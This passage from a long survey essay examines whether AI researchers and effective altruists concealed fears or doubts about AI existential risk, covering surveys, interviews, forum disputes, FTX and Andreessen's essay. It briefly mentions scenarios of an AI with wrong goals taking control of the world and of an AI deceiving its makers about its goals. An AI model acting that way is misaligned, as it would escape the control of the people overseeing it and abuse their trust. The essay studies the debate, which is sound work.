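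When someone mentioned risk, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Mark Zuckerberg both changed the subject to benefits such as safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell replies that the benefits are the reason anyone would build a dangerous system, and that an accident would destroy those benefits, as Chernobyl destroyed much of the nuclear industry. Others, he says, recommended silence. The AI100 report warned that a society that approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion would slow its development or drive it underground. Russell sums up this message as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." He also says the debate was becoming tribal, in that supporters of the technology treat an AI researcher who admits to a serious problem as a traitor, and opponents do the same to a critic who suggests a way to fix it.

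Russell's catalog of bad arguments is convincing, but he infers the motives behind them. The AI100 sentence about robots begins "Unlike in the movies", so it may have been aimed only at Hollywood. The report's warning about fear is also milder than Russell's summary of it. Yampolskiy has more direct evidence that some researchers wanted less talk of the danger. After he and a coauthor published a paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns that such publications could hurt the field's funding. This is one anecdote from a party to the dispute, and it doesn't show whether the senior researchers thought the danger was real, since someone who thought it imaginary would have as much reason to protect the field's funding as someone who secretly feared it.

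### Kaufman's conversations

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer involved in effective altruism, spent most of July 2017 trying to find out why people worried about AI disagreed so sharply with mainstream machine learning researchers. He read most of what the worried side recommended and talked to researchers on both sides. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) thanks fifteen people by name and several more who spoke anonymously. He let each interviewee choose a named write-up, an anonymous one or none, and change their mind at any time.

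Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chose to be named. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he expected machines to match human intelligence eventually but thought the field was still many breakthroughs away. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed with it, because results he tried to replicate often depended on getting many settings just right. He concluded that nobody could yet do useful work on the risk. He thought the safety community's deductions might be consistent with each other, but that nobody was testing them against the world, and that if people could not tell whether they were making progress, they probably weren't. Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, took a similar position in *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017). He granted that AGI could be a serious problem. Before the conversation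 he had looked at two of the papers safety researchers most often recommended, and he liked them as machine learning but doubted they would make AGI any safer.

Neither man seems to be hiding a fear. Both discussed AGI on the record, conceded that it was possible, and gave technical reasons for working on something else. They may be unusual, since people who agree to a named interview are those with the least to hide. Another interviewee is harder to interpret. Kaufman wrote up the conversation and revised it with this person until it accurately reflected their views, but the person then decided not to publish it in any form, evidently for some reason other than inaccuracy. Kaufman did not reveal what those views were.

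Kaufman's favorite guess was that researchers disagreed about whether to work on AI risk because they disagreed about how far away AGI was, but in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) he reported that this was wrong. He finished undecided about how much priority the risk deserved. The researchers he met often had such a low opinion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and of Elon Musk's recent comments that he worried about a lasting split, like the one between scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures and enthusiasts who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them.

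### Grace's survey answers

In 2016, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a larger sample of machine learning researchers with a better guarantee of privacy. The team asked some of them how much people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research. Most of the 118 who answered thought that misunderstanding played a large part, and 74 described the mistakes they saw. Grace (2017) sorted and paraphrased their answers, and the full counts appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents could name more than one mistake, and the table shows the most common answers and one rare one.

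| What worried people get wrong | Respondents (of 74) |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress | 13 |
| They think AI will control people or fight them | 11 |
| They overestimate what current AI can do | 10 |
| They underestimate how far AI is from handling open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| They take their ideas from fiction | 7 |
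| They expect AI to be humanlike or sentient | 6 |
| They *over*estimate how far away strong AI is | 2 |

Grace thought that the complaints about distance and current ability expressed a single view, that the impressive demonstrations were a large share of everything AI could do, that AI often failed when a task changed slightly, and that nobody knew how to make a general system. This persuaded her that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. But she doubted that the respondents had understood their opponents. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they suppose that anyone who is worried expects the danger soon. The question was also vague, because "people's concerns" covered both Russell's argument about badly specified objectives and newspaper stories about killer robots.

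These answers suggest that researchers were unpersuaded. Colleagues would not see them, so respondents had little social reason to invent technical objections. But the same survey showed more sympathy than the field's public conversation suggested. When the team presented Russell's argument in his own words, two thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, and a third said it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. A researcher could, without contradiction, think Russell's problem was real and most of the public's fears were confused. AI Impacts observed that, without a survey, nobody could have known whether the few researchers who spoke up were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

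Researchers also misjudged one another. Their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task varied enormously, yet more than half said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that people wrongly assumed others agreed with them. Such a mistake would be natural in a field where people seldom discussed the question.

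### Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and that five were recommended by others. According to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released eleven of the conversations, Gates contacted participants by cold email, paid them, promised them anonymity and spoke with them by video for 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the participants worked in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

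Three quarters of them said at some point that humanity would build very general AI, though many put it more than fifty years away. Gates then asked them to judge the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Some objectors expected testing to catch the problem or ordinary research to solve it. Others pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too.

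Many of the participants were new to the subject. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment still found the argument for it valid. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. A good part of the field apparently had no settled opinion to hide, since one conversation with a stranger should not have this effect on people who have already weighed and rejected the arguments, or who have long been secretly afraid.

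The figures probably overstate how persuasive the argument was. Gates was clearly interested in the risk and was paying for the participants' time, which gave them a reason to be agreeable. Gates also skipped some questions when participants seemed frustrated or had already rejected the premise. The analysts who labeled the answers could see which participant had given each one, and they called their procedure haphazard. A person could also accept that a system with slightly wrong goals is dangerous without expecting it to kill everyone.

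When Gates's team asked 55 of the participants whether they might work on alignment, 13 showed some interest. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or a professional incentive. The others mostly said they had different priorities, wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or were too far from the forefront of the field to help. Embarrassment was not a prominent reason, but few people would give that reason to an interviewer.

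### Bensinger's explanation and its rival

The most explicit explanation for the silence came from a Twitter conversation a few months later. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and podcast host, asked what people thought of Kerry Vaughan's charge that groups trying to build AGI knew the risks and were recklessly endangering the world. Michael Page replied that these groups did not know the risks, because nobody had laid out the case clearly enough, and that anyone who predicts the end of the world should carry a heavy burden of proof. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that better arguments would help, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that people have trouble understanding anything their pay requires them not to understand.

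Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, disagreed with both. He pointed to dozens of existing introductions, and he thought salaries explained little, since researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming close to having to quit. He thought concern spread slowly because researchers who became worried did not tell their colleagues, and he gave three reasons for their silence. AGI sounds weird, and nobody wants to sound like a weird outsider. Colleagues may hear the worry as an attack on the field. And most scientists are not used to forecasting a technology or holding back research because of its long-term effects. As a result, he thought, researchers kept to vague or distant predictions, argued over whether "AGI" was the right label, or said that the future was not their job. He proposed that everyone say bluntly what they thought.

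Bensinger's theory predicts that researchers will sound more worried in private than in public. If they are simply unpersuaded, they should sound about the same in both. Weirdness is difficult to test this way because it affects belief as well as speech. A researcher who hears a claim that resembles a film plot may keep quiet about it, but may also reasonably think it less likely to be true. The sympathy for Russell's argument in Grace's survey fits Bensinger's prediction, but Littman does not, since he talked about AGI under his own name and was still unconvinced. Gates's follow-up doesn't clearly support Bensinger, even though many more people reported a change of belief than a change in what they did at work. A small change of belief gives nobody much reason to act, and neither figure measures what people told their colleagues.

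The best-supported social pressure on researchers was the fear of seeming to attack the field. Kaufman encountered hostility, and Yampolskiy's senior colleagues objected to a publication because it might affect funding. Such hostility gave worried researchers a reason to keep quiet. But people also resent accusations they sincerely believe are false, so the hostility is little evidence of how many researchers were worried.

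Bensinger's point about forecasting is compatible with the idea that researchers were unpersuaded. He complained that people in normal science don't act on an argument just because it makes sense, and he asked on their behalf where the experimental data were. Littman would have asked that question sincerely. Someone who sincerely thinks that untested reasoning about future machines is weak evidence isn't hiding a belief by declining to discuss it. Bensinger later wrote that the field's calm did not match the probabilities of disaster that researchers gave in surveys. A commenter objected that many researchers distrust abstract arguments so thoroughly that their survey answers may not represent anything they believe.

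This reflects a disagreement about the arguments themselves. Bensinger thought the case for danger easily met a high standard of proof, so the failure of intelligent people to accept it needed a social explanation, while someone who finds the case weak would see no need for one. The interviews support parts of both positions. They also suggest that many researchers had not heard the argument in any detail, a less dramatic point that Bensinger mentioned in passing.

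### How Critch and Krueger thought discussion could fail

Two researchers who took the risk seriously had already listed ways for the conversation to go wrong. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated poor discussion as a hazard in its own right, because a society that cannot talk about a danger will not deal with it. They described four ways this could happen:

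- **Alarmism.** Too many warnings that turn out to be unreasonable make people stop listening to any of them.
- **Politicization.** Opinions on the risk become tied to political ideologies, as opinions on climate change have.
- **Information security.** Researchers come to fear that sharing what they know about the danger would help someone cause it.
- **Science fiction.** The subject reminds people of entertainment, so they take it less seriously than they should.

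Critch and Krueger offered these as possibilities and did not measure how common any of them was. Their list adds a motive that Bensinger left out, the fear of spreading dangerous ideas, which would keep a researcher quiet even among colleagues who completely agreed. The item on alarmism also qualifies Bensinger's advice to be blunt, because candid warnings that prove wrong would make later ones harder to deliver. But Critch and Krueger also cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

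They also asked why computer scientists had written so little technical work on existential risk, and most of their answers involve no hidden fear. Computer science had no custom of discussing the harm a new technology might do. The problem involves so many different interests that a single researcher can hardly take it on. And work that might help prevent a catastrophe usually helps with smaller safety problems too, so researchers naturally describe it in those terms. When they do, readers can't tell from the paper whether its authors worry about extinction.

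Critch and Krueger proposed checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they honestly think about AI's effects. Such a check would have to include those who doubted AI risk, who by then had also been given an unflattering label.

### Yampolskiy's skeptics and deniers

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has worked on AI safety for years, and in *AI Risk Skepticism* he set out to explain why people reject the risk. He began with the abuse that his own side received. Critics had called the worriers Luddites, paranoid, "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies", among dozens of other things. He then sorted the skeptics into six types:

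1. People with no training in AI safety, such as psychologists and web developers.
2. Experts in other parts of AI, who in his view are no more qualified to judge its dangers than an expert on cement is to place emergency exits.
3. Professional skeptics, who doubt things for a living.
4. People who have not read the literature.
5. People who have met only weak versions of the argument.
6. People with a conflict of interest or a psychological bias.

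Yampolskiy reserved the word "denier" for those who reject every concern about AI, including concerns about systems already in use. He thought "skeptic" was a fair word for people who doubt the danger of future superintelligence, since nobody can test a machine that does not exist. But he soon stopped separating the two groups. He modeled his definition of denial on climate change denial, compared the industry's position with that of tobacco and oil companies, and urged people to call out denialism openly. He also repeated suggestions from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, for stopping misinformation about superintelligence. One was to "create reputation costs", which in Kuran's terms would raise the reputational penalty for voicing doubt.

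The comparison with climate science is weak on its main point, scientific consensus. Yampolskiy accused deniers of contradicting such a consensus, but the one he described existed mainly in the AI safety community, which people join because they are worried. He acknowledged that most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical and replied that science does not settle facts by a vote. That is true, but it undermines his own appeal to consensus.

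His typology also has no category for someone who knows the arguments, has nothing to gain and remains unconvinced. Yampolskiy thought such people were very rare, because an intelligent person would find it difficult to study the best literature and still doubt it. Littman had a reasoned objection, but the typology would class him as the wrong kind of expert. Kaufman had spent a month on the question and could not make up his mind, although his own movement gave him every encouragement to accept the arguments.

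To his credit, Yampolskiy called the skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", said science needs healthy skepticism, and disclosed that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished. The label could do little harm to a professor whose department was almost all skeptics, but far more to a doubter whose employer, funders and friends all belonged to the safety community.

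## Doubters inside the safety and effective altruism communities, 2019 to 2024

People who doubt AI risk while working to reduce it depend on people who worry about it for their salaries, grants and often friendships. From 2019 on, several people in or near that position described how it affected what they and others said. Most doubted that the danger was close, that the usual estimates of it were sound, or that the movement was studying it well. Few thought it was imaginary. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of pressure on dissent in general than of hidden disbelief that AI could cause extinction.

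### Funding and friendship

AI safety funding comes from few sources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that since January 2024 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups preparing for powerful AI. Donors connected to EA also pay for much of the training that brings new researchers into the field. Professional and private lives overlap too. The founder of one research organization is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, and according to the article, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, said it was "just so much easier" with someone he already knew.

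This overlap makes a single bad impression more damaging. Suppose there is a one in five chance that any given funder would reject an applicant for openly voicing doubts. If five funders decide independently, the chance that all five would do so is about 1 in 3,000. If they rely on the same advisers or hear the same gossip, it could be close to one in five. An applicant can reason this way without knowing of any doubter who lost a grant.

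But Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so it was paying for an article that warned about its own influence. Nearly everyone at a safety organization would worry about AI risk even without any pressure, because the people who apply to work there are already worried.

Some doubters also leave. One writer on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had belonged to a local EA group since friends founded it but had stopped going. A major reason was that some of those friends now saw AI as an existential risk. The writer worked in language technology, had heard a university lecturer call fear of AI absurd, and said the friends' behavior brought Scientology to mind. Even when doubters are open about their views, as this writer was, their leaving makes the remaining members look more unanimous.

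### Taylor on the incentive to predict AGI soon

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published "The AI Timelines Scam" in 2019. She argued that money and social pressure were pushing forecasts of AGI toward early dates. A project that promises quick results raises more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. When Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was ending in 1992, The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated its threat to get government support. Critics of AI research faced social pressure. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him.

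Taylor also objected to secrecy. One AI organization said that AGI would probably arrive within twenty years, but that it could not reveal many of its reasons because they would help somebody build AGI sooner. One of her colleagues called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. A respected person in the AI risk field had also discouraged Taylor, who doubted that AGI was near, from writing about the technical arguments, for fear that readers who thought them through would speed up the technology. Critch and Krueger later listed the same fear as a reason for worried researchers to keep quiet.

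The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the word "scam" blurred the difference between lying and honest bias, and that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about pressure to predict late dates. Another reader described that pressure, saying that late dates were the respectable view in AI research, especially among people who remembered the AI winters and feared another burst bubble. A third reader pointed out that secrecy could also distort the debate in the doubters' favor, because if people who expect AGI soon keep their best technical reasons to themselves, readers will mostly see arguments that it is far away.

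Taylor said she had little to add to what other critics had written about the technical case for early AGI, and she did not claim to have refuted it. Her essay therefore argues for giving less weight to what interested parties say, which can be taken too far. Six years later, one commenter admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects and conceded that its boosters had been right in 2019 about the direction of change, whatever their incentives.

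### Sempere on the arguments nobody looks for

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster involved in EA, published a long account of his skepticism in January 2023. He thought existential risk from AI was important, but estimates as high as an 80 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 made him uneasy. He distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. He also thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while no comparable group had spent as much effort looking for counterarguments.

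This could mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose there are 20 good arguments to be found on each side. The worried side, which has paid staff and institutes, has found 16 of its 20, while a few doubters writing in their spare time have found four. A newcomer who reads everything and weighs it fairly sees 16 arguments against four and becomes worried, although the two sides are equally strong and nobody has lied. Self-censorship makes the imbalance worse, because if a doubter finds a fifth argument but keeps quiet about it, the newcomer never reads it.

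Whether this happened depends on how many good counterarguments remain undiscovered, which nobody can know. A worried reader could reply that AI companies had billions of dollars at stake and would have paid well for a convincing case that their products were harmless. But Gates's interviews had shown that many mainstream researchers had never encountered the argument for danger in any detail, so they could hardly have been searching for its flaws. Sempere acknowledged that he might be rationalizing a gut feeling, and that he was partly arguing against a version of the worry he had absorbed several years earlier.

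### What people say in "polite company"

Direct admissions of self-censorship are rare. One comes from someone who wrote a post telling EA Forum readers not to feel bad about working on something other than AI. In the comments, the writer added the stronger opinion that EA probably had enough people working on AI already. The writer had left this out for fear of downvotes and had cut the post down to something everybody could accept. The admission came in a discussion where one reader had written that it was fine to think the risk was "wildly overblown", and another, who helped to recruit newcomers, was uneasy about repeating arguments without fully understanding them. The writer may have needed to see others express doubts first, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

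A second forum exchange began with the opposite complaint, that worried people understate their fear. People often say that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but that the chance is worryingly high. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, addressed the suspicion that some people who say this in "polite company" privately expect the worst and are being socially cautious. He wanted people to argue openly. The skeptical blogger titotal agreed, and urged people who think the risk is overblown to make their case "loudly and repeatedly".

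Titotal thought that people within EA faced the opposite pressure. There was "massive social pressure" to take the arguments for doom seriously, in Titotal's view, and people who secretly suspected that it was all nonsense would recite the same formula to be diplomatic. If both suspicions are right, a listener cannot tell whether someone who recites the formula is frightened, scornful or sincere.

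Another commenter saw no conflict, since skeptics could soften their views inside EA while believers softened theirs outside it. The same person warned against reading too much into the feeling of pressure, because people at either end of any range of opinion are likely to feel it, whether or not the consensus is correct. If most people in a group favor a $15 minimum wage, for example, those who want $0 and those who want $40 will both feel they have to moderate what they say.

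Some people who disagreed with the consensus said they had felt little pressure. Matthew Barnett wrote in the exchange that others had mostly ignored his arguments, but he didn't think anyone had censored or maligned him much. When a commenter pointed out that his estimates of extinction risk were close to the community's median, he replied that his values differed from the community's. He would accept a noticeably higher risk in exchange for faster progress, and he was fairly comfortable with humans losing control to AI. Vasco Grilo, far from the median, openly put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in a million, roughly his own chance of being killed by lightning in that time.

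Barnett's experience changed after he cofounded an AI startup. He reported in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent member of the EA community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor", and he compared this reaction to the behavior of a cult. Yet readers on the same forum thanked him when he listed his reasons for optimism about AI. These incidents are limited evidence, but they are consistent with a community that tolerates unusual opinions more easily than work its members think is dangerous.

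### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about the treatment of critics came from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, agreed that studying global catastrophes was vital but argued that existing methods were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. They wanted precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk and handling uncertainty, and room for people with different values. They also wanted the field to consider the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe. Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, recalled that disagreeing with core EA assumptions had become "rather exhausting" by then, and that she and Kemp had hoped to make space for other approaches.

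They said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" by writing the paper. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique of the movement from January 2023, says that several senior figures in the field tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend powerful funders, and that the dispute caused serious conflict within CSER for much of 2021. Cremer also wrote at the time that many of the effective altruists who read drafts had argued respectfully and improved the paper.

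If this account is accurate, the funders did not need to threaten anybody, because senior researchers guessed what would annoy them and acted on the guess. The researchers could therefore have suppressed criticism that the funders would have tolerated. But *Doing EA Better* does not name these researchers, so outsiders cannot check the account. John Halstead, a former researcher at a central EA organization, wrote that he had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp received the treatment they described.

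Public reactions were milder. When Griffes (2023) posted a link to Cremer's essay on the EA Forum, the commenter JWS found "very legitimate concerns" in it, objected to a few potshots, and hoped that Cremer would not give up on the community. Cremer and Kemp were describing what colleagues did before the paper came out, so this response doesn't contradict their account.

The paper's subject matters as much as its reception in judging whether people hid their skepticism about AI risk. The paper attacked the methods behind estimates of every existential risk, and someone could accept all of it and still think that AI might kill everyone. Its reception shows that people could suffer for criticizing the field, but we can only guess whether they would have suffered as much for simply saying that AI risk is low.

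### The anonymous authors of "Doing EA Better"

About ten people wrote *Doing EA Better*. Most worked on existential risk, and most lived on short-term grants or on savings while applying for more funding. In more than 20,000 words, they argued that EA was too uniform, too hierarchical, and too dependent on a few donors. They hid their names mainly out of concern for their funding. Open Philanthropy had an almost dominant role in many areas of existential risk work, as did the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in November 2022. The group believed that word of heretical views would spread among grantmakers, and concluded that for most people "the only robust strategy is to keep your mouth shut."

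Their account of how they found each other describes something close to pluralistic ignorance. Each had reached most of the criticisms alone, and learned only through private conversation that others had too. They added that many effective altruists already agreed, or quickly did once somebody raised the subject privately. Like other claims about silent majorities, this one describes only their own acquaintances.

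They distinguished shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate some charity 12 percent higher, from deep criticism, which challenges the movement's basic assumptions or its prominent figures. They said EA welcomed the first kind and resisted the second. Some critics said they had pretended to be deferential or stupid, and had asked innocent questions that implied an objection. In 2022 an entry in EA's own contest for criticism of the movement warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from crypto billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entrant used a pseudonym out of fear for their career, and won nothing. A related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried was heavily downvoted until the commenter deleted it. FTX failed a few months later, and Bankman-Fried turned out to have committed fraud.

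The authors also blamed the forum's software, which gives some established users up to 16 times the voting power of others and hides comments whose scores fall too low. A score of −5 from 15 votes could come from 13 ordinary upvotes and two strong downvotes worth nine points each. A doubter who assumed that every vote counted equally would see ten people against and five in favor, and would think the group far more hostile than it is.

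Halstead disagreed, and called EA unusually open to criticism. The authors answered that his agreement with the movement's main positions made him a poor judge of its hostility to critics. They also said they could cite few suppressed criticisms because people had suppressed them. Halstead was not persuaded. He thought the authors would not have faced censure for rational arguments, and found it partly self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite pseudonymous posts as proof of fear. He gave examples of critics who had done well, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written a critique of EA views on economic growth when very young and been richly rewarded by the community.

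The authors' point about suppressed criticism is reasonable, but they could use it to defend their theory even if nobody were suppressing anything. Each side argued from the cases it was in a position to see. Halstead knew the critics who had spoken out and prospered, and the authors knew people who had kept quiet. A funder could test whether criticism hurts applicants' chances by giving its reviewers matched grant applications that differed only in whether the applicant had criticized the movement.

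The people who posted on the forum as ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until somebody sent "costly signals" that deep public criticism was safe. Prominent funders had already said they valued pluralism. The group believed them but found this assurance hard to rely on, since a funder who intended to punish critics could say the same thing. A large grant to a severe critic would be more convincing.

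*The number of burner accounts is too damn high* argued that if people were using throwaway accounts as a rational response to their surroundings, the community should fix those surroundings. But it also said that some of the anonymous comments had crossed into "actual cowardice".

### Prizes and praise for skeptics

The community did reward some direct attacks on its forecasts. One widely supported post argued from long-term interest rates that AGI was not close. People who expect enormous wealth or extinction within a few years have little reason to save, so rates should have been high if investors believed AGI was near, and they weren't. Halstead noted that the post criticized much of EA's research on the subject and that he had never heard of its authors. In 2023 a version of it won one of the two $50,000 top prizes in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI risk. Another winning essay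 estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an AI would by default deceive its makers about its goals.

A reader who had argued against parts of Taylor's essay later nominated it for LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019, saying it had set off months of useful discussion.

These cases suggest that the movement was more comfortable with doubt about AI than with criticism of its leaders and donors. The prizewinning argument about interest rates was a challenge to a number, while the rejected contest entry was about whose money the movement took. That is some reassurance for an AI-risk skeptic with a technical argument, but an essay contest offers little protection to an employee who wants to tell a manager that their project is pointless. Contests also favor people who can write in the community's style. That would not have hurt the interest-rate argument, but it would have been a considerable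 problem for the language technologist who had stopped going to meetings.

### How the field passes on its beliefs

Open doubters could also be scarce because of how people enter the field. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and analyzed four places where it maintains itself:

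- online forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- research papers
- prize competitions

One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows online debates about AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Nobody in this story forbids doubt, but people who enter the field this way have read the same books and taken the same career advice, and those who found the books unconvincing probably dropped out earlier.

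According to the abstract for a talk Ahmed gave at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the field's claims. It helps in deciding how much weight to give to agreement among researchers, because a hundred researchers who learned about the risk from the same few authors do not provide a hundred independent judgments. But it cannot show whether those authors were right.

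The study describes one community and, by design, mostly leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics. Without a comparison, a reader cannot tell whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, which also have favorite books, forums and prizes. The study also does not measure what members privately believe.

Independent checking would give doubters a respectable professional role, but the field seems to do little of it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, so the researchers were evidently willing to admit doubts about their own results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with such a check could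 be as high as 28 percent.

### Seventeen experts

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024, reports on interviews conducted with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the safety community had made. The interviewer also asked participants to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to other people's opinions.

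The most common account of catastrophe was the traditional one, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the world. Seven participants accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight cannot be counted on either side, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics.

Alex Turner said that AI systems had not turned out to be genies that take every request too literally. A user could ask for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. He thought an AI might still take over on a person's instructions, but he regarded proposals to pause AI development as a panicked response to baseless theories. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and worried more about extreme, permanent inequality, which she put at about 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that could not follow social and legal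 rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions.

The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. Outsiders mainly saw the views that someone had written down, while many of the relevant ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. Fear need not explain why outsiders missed the disagreement, and Turner, Belrose and Hadfield all spoke under their own names. But when asked about the community's mistakes, interviewees repeatedly mentioned, among other things, too little independent thought, too much insularity, and a habit of putting people off with extreme views.

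The sample makes it hard to say how common dissent was. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, which would tend to bring in more dissenters, but nobody from MIRI was available, which excluded some of the most worried people in the field. Everyone invited also accepted, at least to some extent, that AI posed an existential risk, so a safety worker who secretly rejected that idea could have taken part only by continuing to hide it.

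## The cult charge spreads through the industry, 2022 to 2025

Effective altruism was rich and fashionable in the autumn of 2022. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded FTX to give away 99 percent of the wealth it brought him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), and he planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of the year. FTX failed in November, police in the Bahamas arrested him in December, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Anyone who wanted to discredit the AI safety community could now point to a criminal among its donors.

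The scandal did particular damage because Bankman-Fried had defended reckless gambling in the movement's own terms. Most people value their second million dollars less than their first, which gives them a reason to be careful. According to New Statesman (2023), he argued that this reason disappears for someone who earns money to give it away. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing, with some caveats. Each round raises the expected number of worlds by 2 percent, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything survives all ten is about 1 in 840.

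Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics research team, disliked this kind of arithmetic long before FTX failed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, she recalled an argument she had heard more than ten years earlier from someone who had been to an EA conference, and which she thought was ridiculous. The person told her that if there was even a minute chance that a machine would want to wipe people out, AI was the most important thing to work on, because so many people might live in the future.

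On November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Gebru (2022) argued that the crypto scandal had distracted people from EA's influence on AI research, and that the movement was driving a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. In the later conversation she cited Anthropic as an example, saying it had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. FTX alone had put in about $500 million, as an investment rather than a donation, and the managers of its bankruptcy later sold the stake for more than $1.3 billion.

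Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The collapse of FTX even took an opportunity away from AI-risk skeptics, because it ended a prize from his foundation's Future Fund. The fund had offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger, in either direction.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Investors took up the charge when governments began to consider regulating AI. On June 6, 2023, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published "Why AI Will Save the World" by its cofounder Marc Andreessen. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

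Andreessen's main argument against the risk of extinction was that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. He said evolution never shaped it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that people worried about AI could not name an observation that would prove them wrong. The toaster comparison does not address Stuart Russell's version of the danger, which requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen objective. The complaint about testing is harder to dismiss, and Michael Littman had made a similar one, more politely, in 2017.

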